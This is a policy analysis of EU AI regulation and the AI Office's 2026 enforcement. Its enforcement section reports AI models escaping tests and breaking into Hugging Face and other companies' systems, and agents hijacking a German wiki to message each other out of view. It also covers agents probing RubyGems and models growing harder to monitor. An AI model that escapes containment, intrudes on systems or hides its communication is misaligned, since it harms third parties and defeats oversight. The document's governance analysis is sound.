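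#### What works in the other direction

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to models above the computing threshold or designated by the Commission, and most companies that can afford to train such models are large or very well funded. Small companies and developers of less capable open-source models also have lighter duties, and small companies face lower maximum fines for most breaches.

These measures reduce the disadvantage of being small but do not remove it. The threshold is based on computing power, not company size, so a European start-up that used as much computing power as Google would face the same duties with far fewer staff.

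A single EU law can also help small companies by replacing differing national laws. According to the Commission's impact assessment, diverging national rules keep European cloud providers in their home markets. The Italian provider Aruba has almost 90 percent of its customers in Italy. If every member state had passed its own AI law, Google could have hired lawyers in each country, but a start-up might have operated only in its own.

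#### Which rules delay new models

If the AI Act made Europe much less attractive, large developers might withhold their models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* looked for evidence of this in 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

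GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The UK has similar data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Legal uncertainty may therefore matter as much as how strict a rule is.

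The study provides little evidence about the Act in its current form. Its data include only ten months of the duties for general-purpose models and end before the Commission could enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers, Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex in June. The study also covers four large US developers, so it cannot show whether the rules discouraged small European developers.

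The study does, however, warn about a dependence unrelated to EU rules. None of the four companies delayed a public release in Europe in the first five months of 2026. But by the time GovAI published the study, US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the version of Mythos available to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

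### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU is trying to increase Europe's computing power through programmes separate from the AI Act.

The EU's AI factories give researchers and start-ups access to publicly supported supercomputers to develop and test AI systems. The EU also plans five gigafactories, which would be four times larger and could train the most advanced models. Each would have the computing power of at least 100,000 H100 chips, according to a policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation. By RAND's estimate, one gigafactory would have almost as much computing power as all of Europe had at the start of 2026. All five would have the equivalent of at least half a million chips, about a third of what the United States had at that time. A fund of 20 billion euros would cover roughly a third of the construction costs, implying a total of about 60 billion.

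The Bertelsmann Stiftung brief questions whether a shortage of computing power is the main reason Europe has fallen behind. The think tank interface argues that gigafactories can succeed only if their planners secure enough demand from the start. In the United States, a large AI developer often commits to using most of a new cluster, but Europe has few developers of that size. A gigafactory that filled its capacity by renting to US companies would bring computing power to Europe, but those companies would control the models trained there.

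The EU could also make better use of the chips it has. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend preparing for distributed training, in which data centres in different places train one model together. Several countries could then pool clusters that are each too small to train the most advanced models. This would ease problems with electricity supply and political rivalry over where to build, though it would not add any chips. Europe uses the same US-designed chips as its American competitors, so neither gigafactories nor distributed training would end its dependence on Nvidia.

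### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a technological sovereignty package, a set of measures to give Europe more control over the technology it relies on. It includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a revision of the EU's semiconductor law, an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in the energy sector. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists headline figures of 200 billion euros for data centres by 2036 and 100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories. Most of these are targets for attracting investment, not public money already set aside.

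The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) has two main parts. The first would help companies build data centres faster, partly through special zones with simpler permits, and aims to triple EU capacity within five to seven years. The second covers the cloud services that governments buy. It would require member states to assess how much harm foreign interference or a loss of service could do in different areas of government, then match each area to one of four increasingly strict "assurance levels". At the fourth level, a service must be under full EU control.

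For example, a government might decide that a town's library catalogue needs only the lowest level, while a defence ministry's plans need the highest. Governments could also buy cloud services together and give credit to bids that add value in Europe. The Commission wants European providers to double their market share to 30 percent by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

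That would be a sharp reversal, since their share halved in five years and has not recovered. Whether CADA can achieve it depends largely on how many public services need the higher levels. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) reports that the fourth level would cover only 1 percent of public-sector data.

#### Criticism from Amsterdam

In November 2026 five researchers at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law concluded that the proposal was not ambitious enough. They think large US providers could meet many of the requirements at the two lower levels (University of Amsterdam, *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy*, 2026). The Commission estimates that only 10 percent of uses would need the two upper levels, which exclude non-European providers.

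Their most striking objection is that CADA could make some public bodies more dependent on Big Tech. It would assign many services to the lowest level and limit the extra conditions that authorities can set for them. Kristina Irion, one of the researchers, warned that these rules could stop a public body from deliberately choosing a European provider. The proposal could therefore hold back the Netherlands, which is already trying to reduce its reliance on Big Tech and wants to go further than the EU.

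Common criteria for a "sovereign" cloud would help European providers sell across borders. If each country defines the term differently, a small provider must meet new conditions in every market, while Amazon can afford to meet them all. But this supports common definitions more than it supports the Commission's ceiling on what a city or ministry may ask for. The EU could standardise the four levels and still let any authority choose a higher one.

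The Amsterdam group also criticised the plans for data centres. More capacity does not guarantee more independence if foreign companies build and use it. The researchers found that the plans offered too little protection for the environment and local communities. They questioned why data centres should have priority over other users of land, water and electricity, sharing Oleart and Flores Moleón's concern that the EU treats the growth of AI as desirable in itself. They also considered CADA's support for open-source software limited and largely optional.

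To show what is at stake, the university's announcement says that the EU spends 264 billion euros a year on mostly US technology products and services. The Commission attributes the same figure to the consultancy Astères, but describes it as the amount that EU companies' purchases of cloud software add to the US economy. These are different quantities, and neither measures government spending.

#### Other objections

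CISPE, a trade association for cloud providers in Europe, shares the concern about loopholes for large US companies, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research organisation, makes the opposite criticism. Its *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* argues that the highest levels confuse sovereignty with complete insulation from foreign laws, owners and supply chains, which is unrealistic for the services Europe needs most.

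Both criticisms can be right, because the strictest requirements may be very hard to meet and still apply to too few services to change the market. US companies are also adapting. Amazon is investing 7.8 billion euros in a "European Sovereign Cloud" with staff who live in the EU, and Capgemini and Orange offer Microsoft services through a French joint venture. These arrangements can keep data in Europe, but the customer still depends on US software. The Commission warns that today's leading providers will decide what "sovereign" means unless there is an agreed definition.

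Parliament and the member states still have to agree on CADA. Its effect on market shares, if any, will take years to appear.

### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

Subsidising European alternatives is one way to reduce dependence. Another is to stop dominant companies from using their position in one market to control another. For example, a cloud provider could give its own AI models cheaper computing power than it offers competitors, or include its models in a package that customers already buy.

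The EU can use two kinds of law against this. Traditional competition law lets the Commission investigate a particular company's conduct or merger. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. The DMA covers cloud computing, but by June 2026 the Commission had not designated any company as a gatekeeper for it. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft, and a third into whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud market.

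Whether the DMA should also cover generative AI is more controversial. The law professor Thibault Schrepel argued against extending it in a June 2026 study commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade association that speaks for large technology companies including Google and Amazon. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (Peters, 2026) summarises the study for the association. According to this summary, the DMA already applies when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service such as a search engine, and extending it further would fit AI into categories made for older products. The rules on self-preferencing, for instance, deal with how a platform ranks existing items, whereas a chatbot writes new text. The summary also argues that companies with great power in AI but no designated platform would escape the rules, while their competitors would have to follow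 them.

Anyone who wants to extend the DMA should answer the point about unequal treatment, even though CCIA's members would benefit if the EU accepted the argument. Schrepel's claim that the market is too dynamic for fixed rules is reasonable for AI models, where the leading product changes often. It is much less convincing for the cloud services those models run on, because the same three companies have held about 70 percent of the European market since 2021.

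Schrepel would leave generative AI to case-by-case enforcement, which lets authorities respond to what companies actually do. This approach also has a gap, because merger review can miss acquisitions of companies with low turnover. Nvidia, for example, plans to pay almost 13 billion dollars for Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open-source models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than 250 million euros in EU turnover. Hugging Face earns only about 150 million dollars a year worldwide, which is below that threshold.

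Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to competing chips and cloud providers, and European regulators are examining the promise. Ten civil society organisations have asked for an investigation, warning that Europe could replace its dependence on US models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. The Commission's power to intervene may depend partly on a case about Nvidia's earlier purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai, which was also below the threshold. Nvidia challenged the EU's decision to review that deal, and the Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026.

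## Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. Before then, it could ask companies for information and access but could not require them to provide either. Since then, it has been finding out whether officials can examine a model without its developer's help, which cloud market shares do not show.

Companies responded differently to such requests. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had met officials four or five times without discussing access to its own, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Commission particularly wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It said it would secure access "if needed" once its powers applied, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European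 Commission access to new model*. Before August, Anthropic voluntarily offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### What each power requires from the company

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the office can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. The office needs complete and truthful answers, and it has to know what to ask for, since officials are unlikely to request the results of an internal test they have never heard of.

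Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts to test the model. The company has to give them access through a programming interface or other technical means, and may have to provide source code. Evaluators who get only the public version of a chatbot can learn how well its safeguards work, but much less about what the model could do without them.

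Under Article 93, the office can tell a company to meet a duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models from the European market. The wording of Article 93 contradicts this, but Scannell is right that the power has practical limits. The office depends on the company to carry out the order, and withdrawing a model achieves little if people can still get it online.

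The company may also help design the remedy. Before ordering measures, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how EU competition cases often end. This part of enforcement is the closest to what Oleart and Flores Moleón call co-stewardship, although a company that offers too little can still receive an order it did not help write.

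Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and much of the evidence will be in the company's own records.

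Under Article 101, the maximum fine for companies that refuse information or access is 3 percent of turnover, the same as for other breaches, not the 1 percent that Christoph gives. The difference matters because a lower limit could make refusing to answer cheaper than giving a damaging answer.

The office cannot yet use these powers on every model, because the transition period for older models has not ended. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) recommends that providers work out which of their models the office can already act on and document their reasoning. So the provider usually also makes the first assessment of what the law covers.

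### Staff and outside experts

Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Parliament before August that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Stan put the unit at 36 people in late July and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. The figures may include different groups of staff, and they do not show that the unit has grown.

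The office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August. If the safety unit handled all of them, it would have little more than one person per company, though other units can help. The unit is about a third the size of the Commission's Digital Services Act team. Meta's compliance staff alone far outnumbered that team. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the current number.

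Contracting outside evaluators would help, but Christoph notes that few people are qualified to test the most advanced models. Companies also need these evaluators, because the Code normally requires independent evaluation before release. Someone who has just tested a model for OpenAI is not an ideal choice to check OpenAI's results for the Commission.

The office has added some expertise of its own with a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems. His work includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

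The Scientific Panel is a larger source of independent advice. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms. Most work at universities, and the rest work for independent research, civil society or public-sector organisations. None represents a company, unlike many members of the 2018 expert group. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists every member and links to their declarations of interest, far more than the public can learn about the committee writing the AI standards.

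A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert, with reasons and relevant facts. An alert allows the office to request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also seek information about a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can therefore start an inquiry that the companies do not want. But its members, like officials, cannot see inside a developer's systems, so they also need outside information.

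Three new reporting channels could supply some of them. Anyone can complain about AI systems that the office supervises, and firms that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider. A separate tool lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations securely. The last is the most promising, because staff may know about a failed test or an ignored warning that the company left out of its report. Current and former employees of AI companies had already voiced safety concerns in public by September, so some people are willing to speak.

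### Who told the Commission about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. 高 (2026) reported the criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, after Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had entered three companies' systems during tests. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office.

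The evidence therefore suggests that officials learned of the incident from a company notice rather than a blog post, though they gave no date for the notice. Benifei's complaint may still be partly right. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face had announced the break-in about a week before OpenAI's statement of 21 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. Officials could have read about the attack in that announcement and later heard from OpenAI that its models were behind it.

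On either account, the Commission learned of the intrusion from companies. It could at least compare information from two companies, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. But Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

### Models that are still in testing

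The incident also raised doubts about how far the Act reaches. The law exempts research, testing and development involving models not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers did not specify what happens when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents.

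The facts make the case harder to classify. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, according to the Digital SME Alliance. But OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The company clearly has duties for Sol, but whether it has them for the internal model depends on what the exemption means.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, so doubt about whether companies must report future incidents is not limited to people who want to avoid regulation.

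A broad exemption would make the Commission much more dependent on companies. Developers often use their newest models internally before release, and sometimes never release them. If the Act did not apply to those models, the Commission would learn about them only from companies that chose to tell it, or from whoever the models harmed. But under a narrow exemption, a company might have to meet the full set of duties for an experiment it abandons after a week. The Commission's case-by-case approach avoids that problem, but leaves companies to guess which incidents they have to report.

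### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, wrote that the office had previously been very cooperative and that the requests were less simple than the title suggests.

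Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and the larger group about copyright.

The safety questions covered several subjects:

- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
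- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The office needs little help to find such companies, because anyone can see that a summary is missing. It is much harder to check whether a summary is accurate or whether a company's security is adequate, since officials cannot tell from a website whether a test environment would contain the model.

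Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said some providers had received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. This may have saved time, but a company runs less risk if it gives an incomplete picture in an informal conversation, because Article 101 allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request.

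*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This is one of the more encouraging signs for the office, because its staff recognised that an answer was incomplete and had the authority to demand more.

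### Incidents that outsiders found

Two other cases instead tested the duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki. They used it to exchange messages for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. In May, OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers discovered both cases, and on 5 September OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in the wiki case.

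Reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the hijacked German wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, stated that the company had not reported the case. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence because it comes from a named official of the body that would have received the report, but it does not show that OpenAI filed promptly.

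A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

| Incident | How it came to light | What the AI Office received |
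|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the break-in, then OpenAI identified its models | Notice from OpenAI, before OpenAI's public statement |
| Anthropic models and three companies | Anthropic disclosed it | Notice from Anthropic, before its public statement |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Outside researchers | A report from OpenAI, date unknown; Euractiv disputes that there was one |
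| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent about RubyGems, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. It is especially unclear whether companies must report agents that behave in unintended ways but cause no measurable damage. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was reading the duty narrowly. A company could read it that way in good faith, and officials would still miss the early signs of a larger problem.

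Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about planned remedies. That helps once a report arrives, but not when a company fails to notice an incident or considers it minor. The two cases are the clearest evidence so far that the office depends on company information. They also show that independent researchers can fill some of the gap, at least when a model leaves traces on the public internet. Researchers would probably find no trace of an incident that stayed inside a company's own network.

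### From October's requests to December

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor and whether AI systems could increasingly improve themselves. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen opened the meeting and warned companies to release new models only after they pass safety tests. Her warning was not an order, since the Act leaves the decision to release a model to its developer.

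Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. At that stage the Commission was gathering information and had not opened formal proceedings.

In November, it asked the two companies for more details about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

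Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission still had to ask the developers how many incidents there had been. It had no count of its own and could compare their answers only with what researchers and journalists had uncovered.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet announced a fine or an order to change or withdraw a model.

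### Critics and the problem of self-declaration

Some of the strongest criticism has come from the Commission's political allies. Axel Voss, a German conservative from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. He also accused the Commission of neglecting the question of who is liable when AI causes harm. Benifei, a Social Democrat, wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

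Virkkunen has answered such criticism by pointing to the information requests and promising further enforcement. The requests support that defence, as the office sent them three weeks after its powers began. Benifei's point about initiative is harder to answer, because the office learned of the incidents behind its most detailed questions from companies, researchers or the press. There is no public evidence that its own monitoring found any of them.

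Slow enforcement may also have causes other than dependence on companies. According to Uuk's October newsletter, the New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and the other commissioners were undecided about stepping up AI regulation because of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks if other countries did not follow. Even an office with 400 evaluators might move slowly if the commissioners feared a dispute with Washington.

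In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify declarations such as the computing power used for a model and the results of its evaluations. They also asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

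The computing example is a good one because developers calculate for themselves whether they have passed the systemic-risk threshold. An official could check that calculation against records of the chips used for training. But a start-up's chips often belong to one of the large US cloud providers, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so its records would come from the company under examination. Independent verification of computing power would therefore depend on the concentrated infrastructure that Oleart and Flores Moleón warn about. Their paper links the two problems less specifically.

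Evaluation results are easier to verify in principle. The office could use Article 92 to repeat a sample of a company's tests and compare the results. A sample would be enough because a company that didn't know which tests the office would repeat would have good reason to report them all accurately. But the office would still need suitable access to the model, staff who understand the tests and enough computing power to run them.

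Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may also provide information about OpenAI. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under this law, which requires such services to assess their risks and undergo yearly independent audits. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws connect their risk assessments. This would help with risks from how people use ChatGPT, such as risks to elections or minors. It would help much less with a model that OpenAI has never released, because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models.

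### The Advisory Forum

The Commission has also created an Advisory Forum, through which industry, civil society and academia advise the Commission and the member states' AI Board. On 16 November the forum's members elected two co-chairs for the next two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese AI analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

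This gives civil society a formal position that it lacks in the Signatory Taskforce. The commercial co-chair comes from a small European company, so the commercial side is not only Big Tech. At the November meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, and the Forum considered AI agents and AI companions as possible topics for future advice.

The Forum is still a weak counterweight. It can advise but cannot demand documents, test models or open cases. Its members rely on the AI Office for information about enforcement, and the office relies largely on the companies. The Forum would have more influence if the office also consulted it on the draft guidance that the office discusses with the Taskforce. Companies would then have to defend their reading of terms such as "serious incident" to people with other interests.

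### How fast is fast enough?

The Digital Services Act gives some idea of the normal pace of enforcement. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed, but none of these early cases led to a fine within the first year, according to Christoph. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 would match that timetable, so the absence of fines after four months is not evidence of capture.

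In this comparison, the AI Office had an advantage because companies had already had a year to get used to the duties for general-purpose models before enforcement began. But the team that enforced the Digital Services Act could draw on years of experience with competition cases and could see much of the platforms' conduct by opening an account, which officials cannot do with a model in a closed test.

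An evaluation under Article 92 would reveal more about dependence than a fine would. The Commission could fine a company for a late report without examining a model, but an evaluation would show whether Commission staff can find something the developer missed or left out. The value of that evidence would depend largely on whether the staff received a version of the model with few safeguards and chose the tests themselves.
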